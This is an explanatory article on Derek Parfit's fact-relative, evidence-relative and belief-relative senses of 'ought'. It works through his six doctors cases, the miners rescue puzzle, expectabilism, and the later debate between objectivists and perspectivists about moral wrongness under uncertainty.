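# Parfit's fact-relative, evidence-relative and belief-relative senses of "ought"

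## What are the three senses, and why did Parfit separate them?

In moral philosophy, the fact-relative, evidence-relative and belief-relative senses of "ought" are three standards for judging what a person should do when they do not know every relevant fact. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) set them out in chapter 7 of *On What Matters*, a work on reasons and morality whose first two volumes appeared in 2011. Earlier philosophers mostly contrasted an objective "ought", which depends on the facts, with a subjective "ought", which depends on beliefs, evidence or probabilities. Parfit divided the subjective "ought" into the evidence-relative and belief-relative senses.

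Suppose a woman is driving an injured neighbour to hospital and can go by the bridge, by the ring road or through the town centre. She believes the bridge is quickest, as it usually is. The car radio has just announced that the bridge is closed and the ring road clear, but she was only half listening and still thinks the bridge is open. A lorry has since overturned on the ring road, and now only the route through town will get the neighbour there in time. She ought to take the bridge relative to her beliefs, the ring road relative to the evidence she has been given, and the route through town relative to the facts.

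### The definitions

Parfit starts with "wrong" and turns to "ought" later in the chapter. Jonathan Dancy and Daniel Muñoz, who discuss the chapter in The Philosophers' Magazine, quote his definitions, which come to this:

- An act is wrong in the **fact-relative** sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew every morally relevant fact.
- It is wrong in the **belief-relative** sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true.
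- It is wrong in the **evidence-relative** sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.

The relevant facts are non-moral ones, such as what a drug will do or which road is open. (Parfit has a fourth sense, for acts that are wrong just because the agent believes them wrong.) To apply any of the three definitions, we suppose that a certain description of the situation is accurate and give an ordinary moral verdict on the act in that situation. The definitions differ only in which description they use. The evidence-relative description contains what the agent has decisive reason to believe, even if neither the agent nor anyone else has drawn that conclusion.

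Dancy and Muñoz give an example of an act that is wrong by one standard but not by another. Someone takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for fun, unaware that it contains a deadly poison. The act saves the child's life, so it isn't wrong relative to the facts, but relative to the thrower's beliefs it is petty cruelty. In another version, a kinder person notices that the candy is marked as poisonous to infants but fails to draw the obvious conclusion, and lets the baby keep it. That person acts rightly relative to their beliefs but wrongly relative to both the evidence and the facts.

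Parfit's definitions rely on the "ordinary sense" of "wrong", and Dancy and Muñoz complain that he never explains what that sense is. He comes closest when he mentions an indefinable sense that one can convey by talking of what "mustn't be done", and they suggest reading the definitions with that phrase put in. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, notes that Parfit introduces the ordinary sense as the one people use of agents who know all the morally relevant facts. The three standards give the same answer for such agents, so that is the natural place to fix a meaning before ignorance complicates it. But Kiesewetter also points out that a few pages later Parfit says what rescuers "ought" to do in the ordinary sense when they do not know where some trapped miners are. His charitable reading is that Parfit there means the judgment people make before anyone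 has distinguished any senses.

The complaint is fair, but less serious than it might seem. To use the definitions, readers must already be able to say whether a fully informed agent's act is wrong, and most can. They do not need an analysis of wrongness, and omitting one keeps the scheme open to rival moral theories. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both use it while reaching different verdicts on the fully informed case. Without an analysis, however, it is unclear which sense a speaker means by saying only "that was wrong" of an ignorant agent's act.

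Parfit defines the senses of "ought" in terms of reasons rather than ordinary wrongness. On his view, a fact gives someone a reason when it counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone is aware of it. In the fact-relative sense, people ought practically to do what they have decisive reasons, or most reason, to do. The evidence-relative and belief-relative senses concern the reasons they would have if the relevant beliefs were true. Kiesewetter quotes an example from early in Parfit's book. You believe that you must run from a poisonous snake to save your life, when in fact only standing still will save you. Parfit says you ought "rationally" to run, though you have no reason to run and a decisive reason not to. Your false belief gives you only what he calls an apparent reason. Parfit (2001) had already made a similar point about a dangerous treatment. He argued that if it would save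 your life but you do not know that it would, you have most reason to take it, yet you would be irrational to do so. The scheme covers practical reasons in general, and neither example is about morality, since only your own life is at stake.

The clause "if these beliefs were true" works well for outright beliefs, such as the belief that the bridge is open, but badly for beliefs about chances. Someone who thinks two possibilities equally likely, as the miners' rescuers do, may have no false beliefs to correct. Supposing those beliefs true then changes nothing, and the definition yields the fact-relative answer, which the agent cannot work out. Kiesewetter takes this as a counterexample to the analysis. It is certainly a reason to treat the definitions as a sketch that needs an account of probability.

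### From two kinds of rightness to three

Parfit arrived at the scheme gradually. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) draws only one distinction, between objective rightness, which depends on an act's actual effects, and subjective rightness, which depends on what the agent "believes, or ought to believe" about them. Subjective rightness so defined combines two standards, what the agent believes and what she ought to believe, which can conflict, as they do for the woman who half heard the radio.

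Four years later he chose between them. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft defending act consequentialism (the theory that the right act is the one with the best outcome), Parfit (1988) calls an act objectively right if the agent ought to do it given knowledge of all the morally relevant facts. This is very close to his later fact-relative sense. An act is subjectively right if the agent ought to do it given what the agent has reason to believe at the time. If I have every reason to think that my act will save your life, but it kills you, the act is subjectively right and objectively wrong. Parfit notes in a footnote that other writers make subjective rightness depend on what the agent actually believes. He does not, because if an agent's beliefs are unreasonable, "they cannot justify his acts."

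What Parfit called subjective rightness in 1988 is therefore what he later called evidence-relative rightness. The draft treats actual belief only as something to guard against. In 2011 Parfit keeps both of the old standards and adds one for actual belief. This is consistent with the footnote, because calling an act right relative to a foolish belief does not imply that the belief justified it. The new standard is useful in his discussion of blame, which follows from six cases about doctors.

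### The six doctors

In each case, a doctor gives a patient a treatment that either saves or kills the patient. *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011), a blog post written as the book came out, has the fullest summary. In the table, "right" means only "not wrong".

| Case | Relative to the facts | Relative to the evidence | Relative to the doctor's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The doctor believes, without justification, that the treatment will save the patient. It kills, as it was almost certain to do. | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
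| 2. The doctor believes, without justification, that the treatment will kill. It saves the patient, as it was almost certain to do. | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3. The treatment is almost certain to kill. It saves the patient, as the doctor unjustifiably believed it would. | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 4. The treatment is almost certain to save the patient. It kills, as the doctor unjustifiably believed and hoped it would. | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
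| 5. The treatment is almost certain to save the patient, and the doctor justifiably believes that it will. It kills. | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 6. The treatment is almost certain to kill, and the doctor justifiably believes that it will. It saves the patient. | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

An act can be right or wrong by each of the three standards, which allows eight combinations. Parfit leaves out the two in which all three standards agree, since the distinction isn't needed there. In one, a competent doctor cures a patient as expected, and in the other, a competent poisoner kills someone as expected. The remaining six are all the ways in which the standards can disagree.

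The six cases come in mirror-image pairs, and in each pair one standard gives a different verdict from the other two. That standard is belief in cases 1 and 2, evidence in 3 and 4, and fact in 5 and 6. Parfit uses each pair against someone who would use only that standard. *Parfit, Derek* (2012), another reader's blog notes on the chapter, sets out the argument in the same order. Someone who used only the belief-relative sense would have to say that the first doctor simply acted rightly, despite giving a patient something almost certain to be fatal. Someone who used only the evidence-relative sense would have to say that the fourth doctor simply acted rightly, despite meaning to kill the patient and doing so. Someone who used only the fact-relative sense could say only that the fifth doctor acted wrongly, though that doctor had good grounds for the treatment and was very unlucky.

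So Parfit concludes that people should use "wrong" in all of these senses. Otherwise, he writes, they will miss some important truths and "may needlessly disagree". Two colleagues arguing over whether the fifth doctor did wrong may agree about what happened, what the doctor knew and how much blame is due. If so, their disagreement ends once each says which standard they are using. The cases show that no single verdict records everything worth recording about these doctors, but whether the extra verdicts require extra meanings of "wrong" is a separate question.

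### Blame and luck

Parfit uses the senses for different purposes. For questions about blame, remorse and indignation, he relies mainly on the belief-relative sense, which concerns what the doctor would have been doing if the doctor's non-moral beliefs had been true. In cases 2, 4 and 6, the doctor would have been killing a patient on purpose. These doctors are blameworthy, and the recovery of two of the three patients makes no difference to their blame.

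This is a larger change from the earlier work than it looks. The 1988 draft also says that blame should follow subjective wrongness, but there subjective wrongness depends on what the agent had reason to believe. If that rule is applied literally to the table, doctors 1, 3 and 6 are to blame, even though 1 and 3 were trying to help. Doctors 2 and 4 set out to kill but are not to blame, because the evidence favoured the treatment they chose. The evidence-relative and belief-relative tests agree only on doctor 6, who is to blame on both, and doctor 5, who is to blame on neither. The result for doctors 2 and 4 is implausible, and a theory whose only subjective standard is the evidence lacks a term for what they did wrong, which a separate belief-relative sense provides.

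Cases 1 and 3 are harder. People blame doctors for carelessness, and Parfit wrote in 1984 that a doctor deserves blame for doing what was very likely to kill a patient, even if the patient lives. That seems to apply to doctor 3 as well as doctor 6. By 2011, according to *Parfit, Derek*, he no longer counts a failure to believe what the evidence supports as a moral failing in itself. A defender of the belief-relative test can still account for much of the ordinary view by looking at the doctor's earlier choices. If the doctor skipped a check last week while aware that patients might suffer for it, skipping it was wrong relative to the doctor's own beliefs at that time, and the doctor is to blame for that. This defence doesn't cover a doctor who was never aware of any risk. On the belief-relative test, that doctor is incompetent, perhaps dangerously so, but not to blame. Some readers will think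 this is the right answer, and others will think it is a reason to make blame depend partly on the evidence.

Cases 2 and 4 raise a different problem, about luck. The doctors hold the same unjustified belief, have the same murderous aim and face the same evidence. One patient lives and the other dies, but nothing about the doctors explains the difference. On what Parfit calls the Kantian view, blameworthiness never depends on luck, so both doctors are equally to blame. The name recalls Immanuel Kant's remark that a good will keeps its full worth even if misfortune stops it from achieving anything, though it is disputed whether Kant would have said quite the same of a bad will. On the semi-Kantian view, blame depends partly on luck, so both doctors deserve a great deal of blame, but the one whose patient died deserves more.

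Parfit sides with the Kantians and, as *Parfit on Moral Concepts* reports, thinks the semi-Kantian compromise much less plausible. The semi-Kantian can appeal to common practice, since many legal systems punish murder more heavily than attempted murder. But the three senses let a Kantian accept that something is worse about case 4 without assigning any extra blame. The fourth doctor's act was wrong in the fact-relative sense, while the second doctor's was not, and everyone has reason to regret it more because a person died. The semi-Kantian has to show that this further wrongness also adds to the doctor's blame, even though the two doctors differ only in how their patients' bodies responded.

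An act can also be wrong in the fact-relative sense without anyone being to blame. In the 1988 draft, Parfit discusses a familiar jibe against utilitarians, that on their theory Hitler's parents acted wrongly in having a child. He says the claim sounds absurd because people hear it as an accusation. It means only that the act would have been wrong if the parents had known what would come of it, which they could not have known.

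### What the fact-relative sense is for

According to *Parfit, Derek*, Parfit calls the fact-relative senses the most fundamental and uses them to work out which moral principles are true. Someone who wants to know whether a promise still binds when breaking it would do slightly more good has to suppose the consequences known. Otherwise they may mistake an answer about the consequences for an answer about the principle, or the reverse. The passages that Kiesewetter quotes also show the importance of the fact-relative "ought" to Parfit, who identifies it with the "ought" of decisive reasons and holds that reasons are what is fundamental. The fact-relative sense may still seem unnecessary if blame follows belief and if, as Parfit holds, a person deciding what to do must go by the evidence. The blog post *Parfit on Moral Concepts* concludes that Parfit in effect gives the notion up, and that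 it never marked a moral quality of acts. Parfit's text counts against this reading. The remark that comes closest to supporting it, that "we can ignore the fact-relative sense", is explicitly about people who are trying to decide what to do.

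## Which sense should guide a decision when the facts are unknown?

Parfit uses a rescue case to show why people making a decision should not aim at fact-relative rightness. Floodwater is rising in a mine, and 100 miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B. The rescuers cannot find out which in time, and on their evidence the two are equally likely. They can close only one of three floodgates.

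| | Lives saved if the miners are in shaft A | Lives saved if the miners are in shaft B | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Close gate 2 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Close gate 3 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The last column shows the sum of each possible number of survivors multiplied by its probability. For gate 1 that is 100 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 50. Parfit thinks it clear that the rescuers ought to close gate 3.

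The verdict can hold even when the odds are uneven. Let *p* be the probability that the miners are in shaft A. Closing gate 1 then saves 100*p* lives in expectation and closing gate 2 saves 100(1 − *p*), while closing gate 3 always saves 90. Gate 1 is therefore better than gate 3 only when *p* is above 0.9, and gate 2 is better only when *p* is below 0.1. Rescuers who are 85 per cent sure of shaft A should still close gate 3. These thresholds assume neutrality about risk. Someone who thinks it especially bad to gamble with lives would want *p* to be even higher before closing gate 1.

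Muñoz and Spencer point out in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* that the mine case goes back to a footnote in Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). Frank Jackson published a medical case with the same structure in 1991, which Sepielli quotes in full in *Subjective and Objective Reasons*. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She ought to prescribe drug A, and the safe option is better by a much larger margin here than in the mine case. If relief is worth 8, a cure 10 and death −1,000, Jill would have to be more than 99.8 per cent sure which drug was the cure before prescribing it.

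### Aiming at the best and missing

Closing gate 1 is right in the fact-relative sense if the miners are in shaft A, and closing gate 2 is right if they are in shaft B. The rescuers know that closing gate 3 is wrong in that sense either way. In the 1988 draft, which has a version with ten miners, Parfit says the cautious choice is "certain to be objectively wrong", although it is what the rescuers ought to do. So "try to do what is right in the fact-relative sense" is bad advice, because people who followed it would close gate 1 or gate 2 and run an even risk of killing everyone.

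In the draft, Parfit considers a natural amendment, that we should do whatever is *most likely* to be right in the fact-relative sense, and calls it too simple. The amended advice still rules out closing gate 3, because gates 1 and 2 each have an even chance of being the right one to close and gate 3 has no chance. It goes wrong by treating all failures to do the best as equal, whether ten people die or a hundred.

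In 2011 Parfit adds a different argument, which applies to people who have a settled belief. Suppose I believe that I must act in a certain way to save your life. I may admit that I could be mistaken, but I cannot try to do what would in fact save you instead of what I believe would save you, because from my point of view they are the same act. Trying to do what is right given the facts is therefore harmful in the miners case, but in this case it is no different from acting on my beliefs.

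### Expectabilism

According to *Parfit on Moral Concepts*, Parfit's alternative is to judge acts by their expected results, a view he calls "expectabilism". On this view, we should choose the act that would make things go "expectably-best". Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, quote his explanation, which uses figures of 50 and 90 lives, and remark that few disagree. The 1988 draft already contains this method under the name "expected goodness", with possible harms subtracted. If an act has a 0.5 probability of saving twenty people and a 0.2 probability of killing five others, its expected goodness is 10 − 1, or nine lives.

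In the passage that Kaczmarek and Lloyd quote, the probabilities are those given "our beliefs or the available evidence", but beliefs and evidence can support different probabilities. Suppose a rescuer took a phone call from the mine an hour ago, wrote down "shaft A", pocketed the note and forgot about it. Her evidence makes shaft A 95 per cent likely, but she still thinks the odds are even. She ought to close gate 3 relative to her beliefs, and gate 1 relative to her evidence, which saves 95 lives in expectation.

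Parfit says that when we don't know all the facts, we can ask what we ought to do in the evidence-relative sense. The example of the forgotten note suggests why that is the better question. The rescuer will not normally notice a gap between what she believes and what her evidence supports. But asking what her evidence supports gives her a reason to check her pockets, while asking only what follows from her beliefs does not.

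The facts still matter under expectabilism, because nobody can calculate an expectation without the 100s, 0s and 90s in the table, which are the results each choice would have if the miners were in a given shaft. The rescuers should ignore the fact-relative *verdict*, which records which act is best in each column but not by how much. One can agree about gate 3 without being a consequentialist, because only lives are at stake and saving the larger expected number violates no one's rights.

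### What happens if the beliefs are already true?

The miners case also shows a flaw in the clause "if these beliefs were true" in Parfit's definitions. The rescuers' beliefs about the odds and the gates are already true. So if the miners are in shaft A, the definition implies that the rescuers ought, in the belief-relative sense, to close gate 1, which is plainly the wrong result. The rescuers can even work out in advance that the definition rules out closing gate 3, whichever shaft the miners are in.

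Kiesewetter sets out this objection in a note and credits it, along with other problems for the analysis, to Jacob Ross's 2006 doctoral dissertation. He thinks the definition works only if the two oughts always agree from the agent's own point of view, and in the mine case they don't. He also cites a repair that Mark Schroeder suggested in 2009, but does not say whether it succeeds, because he thinks Parfit would face a deeper problem either way.

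We can't replace the rescuers' uncertainty with real chance and still suppose that their beliefs are true. If a fair coin toss were going to settle the miners' location after the gate closes, even someone who knew every present fact would choose gate 3. But the rescuers know that the miners are already in one shaft or the other, so supposing a future coin toss contradicts their beliefs.

The "ordinary sense" of "ought", in which Parfit says the rescuers ought to close gate 3, may help. He can't mean the fact-relative sense, because he uses the case to reject the claim that we ought to *try* to do what is fact-relatively right, and Kiesewetter observes that this claim would be close to a tautology if its "ought" were fact-relative. Suppose instead that the ordinary "ought" already allows for ignorance. If we then grant the rescuers' beliefs but leave them just as ignorant, they ordinarily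 ought to close gate 3, which is the right answer. But the definition then no longer explains how ignorance affects what people ought to do, since anyone applying it must already know that. This reading is also hard to reconcile with Parfit's tying the ordinary sense to fully informed agents. And it doesn't help his definitions of "ought" in terms of decisive reasons, which depend on a fact the rescuers don't know.

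For this case, the definition in Parfit's 1988 draft is better than the one that replaced it. It concerns what I ought to do "given" what I have reason to believe, which avoids the problem more simply because it doesn't require supposing that anything is true. The rescuers have reason to think the odds are even, and given that, they ought to close gate 3. "Given" is vague, but in the same draft Parfit makes it precise for consequentialists with the formula for expected goodness.

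Sepielli instead defines the subjective "ought" in terms of trying. On his proposal, I subjectively ought to make my best *try* at acting on the objective reasons that apply to me, where the quality of a try depends on probabilities. He compares this to an attempt at making money. An investor's best attempt may be a dull fund that she knows will not be the year's top performer. Similarly, closing gate 3 is the best attempt at saving miners, even though it is not an attempt at doing the *best* thing.

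### Kiesewetter's dilemma

The deeper problem, and the main subject of Kiesewetter's 2012 paper, is that Parfit ties normativity to reasons and reasons to facts. On the natural reading of his view, a claim is normative only if it is, or implies, a claim about reasons. People have decisive reason to do what they would do if they were fully informed and responded properly to what they knew. A fully informed rescuer would leave gate 3 alone. Yet Parfit holds that people should decide by the evidence-relative and belief-relative oughts, which favour gate 3. So he allows oughts that don't imply a decisive reason to act on them. In his snake example, the person who rationally ought to run has no reason to run at all.

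If Parfit denies that the evidence-relative and belief-relative oughts are normative, then the only oughts that matter when people make decisions are not normative. That is hard for anyone to accept, especially Parfit, who thinks that whatever matters is normative.

If Parfit answers yes, he has to weaken the connection between normativity and reasons. He does so in places, writing that "normativity involves reasons or apparent reasons". But he also holds that the apparent reasons created by false beliefs don't count in favour of any act, so Kiesewetter asks why they should be normative rather than merely *apparently* normative.

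Jonathan Way defended the apparent-reasons view in 2009 by pointing out that people who think there are no normative truths must also deny claims like "if her beliefs were true, she would have a reason to run". Kiesewetter accepts this but thinks it is not enough to defend the view, because the same applies to claims about what you would have reason to do if a random stranger's beliefs were true. You can ignore those claims when you decide what to do, but the rescuers cannot ignore what they ought to do given their own evidence. This difference needs an explanation, and Kiesewetter doubts that anyone can give one without appealing to actual reasons.

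Parfit's remarks about trying suggest an answer. I can respond to the facts only through my own beliefs about them, not through a stranger's. This explains why a deliberating person looks to her own beliefs, and it somewhat weakens the comparison with the stranger. But it falls short of what Kiesewetter asks for. Being able to act only on my beliefs doesn't show that I *ought* to do what they support, and the person facing the snake still has no reason to run.

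Kiesewetter considers a different reply on Parfit's behalf. The belief-relative and evidence-relative oughts might imply actual reasons for *attitudes* rather than for acts. We might have reason to approve of rescuers who close gate 3 and to criticise those who gamble, even though nobody has decisive reason to close gate 3. Our own beliefs would then matter in a way that a stranger's do not, because people judge us by how we act on ours. Kiesewetter rejects this reply because it doesn't explain why an ought should require one act when all the reasons for acting favour another, or why anyone should care about complying with it. More importantly, the rescuers want to know which gate to close, and what others should think of them afterwards is secondary. He reports that Parfit agreed in correspondence that reasons for attitudes alone cannot explain how this ought guides action.

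That last point seems right, and it leaves Parfit in difficulty. Kiesewetter's solution, a form of perspectivism, is to make decisive reasons depend on the agent's evidence, so that the rescuers have decisive reason to save the 90. Reasons can still be facts on this view, because evidence can consist of facts, such as the fact that the snake looks about to strike. To accept this, Parfit would have to give up the claim that we have most reason to do what we would do if we knew everything.

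### The New Miners Puzzle

Muñoz and Spencer argue against the view that the fact-relative ought is the ideal guide, which people do without only when they cannot tell what it requires. That view is consistent with everything said so far about gate 3. They use the older terms "objective" and "subjective", and they consider only agents whose beliefs fit their evidence, so the belief-relative and evidence-relative senses coincide in their discussion.

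The original case refutes the principle that if you know an act is objectively wrong, it can't be what you subjectively ought to do. The rescuers know that closing gate 3 is objectively wrong, but they subjectively ought to close it. A second principle, which Muñoz and Spencer call the Positive Link, looks much safer. It says that if you know you objectively ought to do something, then you subjectively ought to do it. Sepielli's rationale is that if you are sure you objectively ought to do something, you can simply act on that, and it would be incoherent to conclude that you subjectively ought to do something else.

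Their version of the mine has no gates. Instead, the rescuers can block shaft A, shaft B or neither. Blocking the right shaft saves all 100 miners, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and blocking neither saves 90.

1. The rescuers know that either they objectively ought to block shaft A or they objectively ought to block shaft B.
2. If you objectively ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, then you objectively ought to do the other thing too. If you ought to call your aunt, you ought to call someone.
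3. Blocking shaft A entails blocking a shaft, and so does blocking shaft B. Wherever the miners are, the rescuers objectively ought to block a shaft.
4. The rescuers can work this out, so they *know* that they objectively ought to block a shaft.
5. By the Positive Link, they subjectively ought to block a shaft.
6. But they subjectively ought to block neither.

A critic who wants to keep the Positive Link will attack step 2, the principle of upward monotonicity, which has two well-known counterexamples. Alf Ross observed in the 1940s that if you ought to post a letter, monotonicity implies that you ought to post it or burn it, which sounds absurd. In Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example, Professor Procrastinate ought to both accept an invitation to review a book and write the review, so monotonicity implies that he ought to accept. But if he accepted, he would never write the review, which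 would be worse than declining, so it seems false that he ought to accept.

Muñoz and Spencer reply that "post it or burn it" may sound bad only because listeners infer that either will do, though that isn't part of its meaning. They add that the negated sentence "You don't have to wear a tie or scarf" seems to entail that you don't have to wear a tie, as it should if monotonicity holds. They also say the principle need only hold for the rescuers. People who knew where the miners were would block the right shaft, and in doing so they would block a shaft.

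The critic's best reply is to develop the comparison with Procrastinate. Suppose the miners are in shaft A, but the rescuers would pick shaft B if they decided to block one. Then deciding to block a shaft would kill all the miners, just as accepting would lead to no review. If the objective ought takes account of how the rescuers would guess, they objectively ought *not* to block a shaft. Since they don't know whether they would guess correctly, they don't know whether they objectively ought to block one, and step 4 fails. This reply doesn't work on Parfit's definition, because fact-relative rightness depends on what people ought to do if they knew the facts, and then they wouldn't be guessing. So the puzzle is a strong objection to Parfit's fact-relative ought, but a weaker one to an objective ought that takes the agent's likely mistakes as given.

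If the puzzle stands, we must either reject the Positive Link or restrict it to fully specific acts, which leave nothing further to choose. "Block a shaft" is not such an act. But Muñoz and Spencer use another rescue case to show that this restriction excludes too much. An avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in one of two caves, each equally likely, and the team leader must choose which cave to try first and whether to send snowmobiles. Going to the right cave first saves 100 climbers with snowmobiles and 90 without. Going to the wrong one first saves 50 with them and 40 without. The leader obviously ought to send the snowmobiles, though she doesn't know which fully specific plan is best.

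The cases differ in how much good each choice does. Sending snowmobiles saves ten more people whichever cave the team tries first. Blocking a shaft may save ten more people than blocking neither, or ninety fewer. Muñoz and Spencer therefore propose that the leader should be guided by what she knows about the *value* of her options. The fact that she objectively ought to send the snowmobiles gives her no further guidance, and they conclude that the objective ought "is not so normative after all."

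Even their replacement has an exception, which they describe in a footnote. Suppose the leader's record shows that she picks the wrong cave 90 per cent of the time when she sends snowmobiles, because of an unconscious wish to see them in majestic empty caverns, and only half the time when she doesn't. Sending them would still save ten more people at either cave. But she can expect to save 55 climbers with snowmobiles (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100) and 65 without (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 90), so she ought to leave the snowmobiles behind.

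## Are there several senses of "ought", or one question with a disputed answer?

Gomez is looking for her wallet in the dark, and Chen is standing by the light switch. The switch is wired to a bomb that will kill twenty people, but all Chen's evidence suggests that flipping it will just turn on the light. Peter Graham uses this case in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021) to introduce the dispute between objectivists, who say it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch, and perspectivists, who say it would not. Parfit can say that flipping it is wrong relative to the facts and right relative to the evidence. Many philosophers think this leaves out the question they most want answered, whether Chen ought to flip the switch, full stop.

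### Dividers and Debaters

Sepielli distinguishes Dividers, who separate several senses of "ought", from Debaters, who argue over what a person simply ought to do. He counts W. D. Ross, Holly Smith, Dale Dorsey, Parfit and himself as Dividers, and G. E. Moore, Judith Jarvis Thomson, Michael Zimmerman, Errol Lord and Graham as Debaters. Dividers tend to think the Debaters' question is merely verbal, while Debaters tend to think Dividers are avoiding a real question and studying concepts of minor importance.

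The lists are rough. Sepielli counts Ross as a Divider because of a 1939 book, but Graham and Kiesewetter both read that book as siding with perspectivism. A philosopher can also be a Divider about "ought" and a Debater about "obligation". Moderate Dividers accept only one subjective sense and debate whether it depends on beliefs or evidence, whereas Parfit distinguishes a belief-relative sense from an evidence-relative one.

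In *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question*, Dorsey (2012) describes a court that punishes Dave for Roger's murder on very strong evidence. Much later, Miles confesses to having framed Dave. It seems natural to say that the people who punished Dave made the right decision on their evidence but did the wrong thing. For Dorsey, the subjective verdict bears on their character and on whether to blame them, while the objective one answers the question "Did I do the right thing?" The Debaters can use that last claim, because if one of the senses answers the plain question, people can disagree about which sense it is.

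### The deliberative "ought"

Philosophers in this debate can accept that Parfit's senses exist. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, uses relativised "oughts" to state the rival views. According to objectivism, you ought to do something if and only if you ought to do it relative to all the facts. According to evidence-relative perspectivism, which he defends, you ought to do it if and only if you ought to do it relative to the evidence available to you. He sets aside a belief-relative version, partly because it seems to let people escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth.

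People use the "ought" on the left-hand side of these definitions when they ask "What ought I to do?" in order to decide. Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, calls it the deliberative "ought". Kiesewetter argues that it must have a single sense because it is connected with intention. It is irrational to conclude that you ought to do something and not intend to do it. You can consistently believe that you ought to flip a switch relative to one body of information and ought not to relative to another, but you cannot rationally intend both to flip it and not to.

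Fox adds that repeating the distinction does not help. Jill, the doctor who can prescribe a safe drug or gamble on one of two others, may know that she subjectively ought to prescribe the safe one and objectively ought not to. She still has to settle what she ought to do all things considered. Telling her that this phrase also has a subjective and an objective sense leaves her with the same question.

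This argument shows that a person needs one answer each time she decides, but not that "ought" has the same meaning every time. Sepielli suggests that a Divider can say people decide by the objective "ought" when they are certain of the relevant facts and by the subjective "ought" when they are uncertain. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a blog post replying to Graham, raises a different doubt. It suggests that people who ask the deliberative question are asking what to do relative to the *relevant* evidence, and that no fact settles whose evidence is relevant.

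Debaters can also point out that they are careful users of the language who still think they disagree with one another, even though they have often been told that they are talking past each other. Sepielli accepts that this is some evidence for their view. A Divider can reply that they do disagree, but about which notion matters more or which one the word "ought" stands for. This reply would be more convincing if Debaters accepted it.

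### Do obligations change with the evidence?

Suppose a bomb-disposal officer phones to warn Chen just before she flips the switch. Objectivists say that flipping it would have been wrong all along and that she has now found this out. Perspectivists seem to have to say that the call *made* it wrong. Objectivists' main complaint is that an obligation should not change with what people believe or have evidence for.

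Advice makes the complaint harder to dismiss. Kiesewetter imagines that someone who knows which of Jill's drugs is the cure tells her, "You ought to give C!" This sounds true, yet her evidence until then favoured the safe drug. His reply relies on the role of time in ought-claims. By the time Jill acts, the advice will be part of her evidence.

Ordinary advice may not favour objectivism, because, as *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* points out, partly informed advisers say "ought" too. Suppose Jill's adviser doesn't know which drug is the cure, but knows of a fourth drug that is as safe as A and works faster. "You ought to give that one" is good advice, and it sounds just as true as "You ought to give C". Objectivism implies that it is false, and both Jill and her adviser know that a fully informed doctor would prescribe something else.

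Perspectivists also appeal to the intuition that Chen does nothing wrong. Graham replies that she does wrong blamelessly, like someone who takes a stranger's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake. That person still violates the owner's right, though indignation would be out of place. Graham adds that Chen would be blameworthy for *not* flipping the switch, since as far as she knows she would be refusing to give harmless help.

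### Knowingly doing wrong

The cloakroom reply depends on the agent not knowing that the act is wrong. But the rescuers in the mine case know that closing gate 3 is not the best option and is therefore wrong if objectivism is true. So Zimmerman objects that objectivism makes a morally conscientious person knowingly do wrong.

Graham answers that wrongness comes in degrees, and that a conscientious person cares about the degree. *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* defends objectivism in the same way. In the miners case, we might measure how wrong an act is by how many more people the best act would have saved. Closing gate 3 is then wrong to degree 10, wherever the miners are. Closing gate 1 has an even chance of being wrong to degree 100, so its expected degree of wrongness is 50. The conscientious objectivist therefore closes gate 3, accepting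 that she will do a minor wrong to avoid risking a grave one.

That is the right gate, but the decision now depends on a calculation of how wrong each option might be, not on the verdict "wrong" alone. A Divider would call the result of that calculation the subjective "ought". Kiesewetter makes a related point. If rational people intend what they judge they ought to do, an objectivist Jill who believes she ought not to give the safe drug must intend not to give it, and so must gamble with her patient's life to cure a minor skin complaint. An objectivist can deny that intention must follow this "ought", but the connection with intention was Kiesewetter's main reason for thinking there was a single deliberative "ought" to argue about.

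Graham also uses the conscientious person to argue against perspectivism, in the book and later in *Subjectivism and the morally conscientious person's concern to avoid acting wrongly* (2024). In the book, he holds that her concern not to act wrongly now is the same as her concern not to act wrongly in future. This might trouble a perspectivist because, if wrongness depended on evidence, I could avoid doing wrong tomorrow by arranging to be misinformed, and no conscientious person would want to do that.

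But objectivism has a similar problem, which the 2021 blog post calls moral stunting. Less is required of people who can do less, so I could also avoid future wrongdoing by making myself incompetent. A conscientious person would not want that either, even if she became incompetent through no fault of her own. This suggests that she ultimately cares about how good her options are and which she takes, rather than about avoiding wrongdoing as such.

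In *The Case of the Miners*, Andrić (2013) defends perspectivism about the mine case, which he calls "subjectivism", by considering how we would judge our choice in hindsight. In his version, ten miners are trapped, and blocking neither shaft will cost one life. If we block shaft A and find all ten alive, we will still think that we took an irresponsible risk and ought not to have done it. He contrasts this with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid doing so, and who concludes that he acted wrongly when he learns the truth.

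It still sounds right to say "If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A." Andrić reads this as a claim about what ought to *be*, like "This earthquake ought not to have happened." On this reading, blocking shaft A would be the best thing to happen, but it doesn't follow that we ought to do it. He also argues that we ought not to save all ten, because we would be blameworthy for saving them by luck, and people are blameworthy only for what they ought not to do. Given what he says about Chen, Graham has to reject that last premise about blame.

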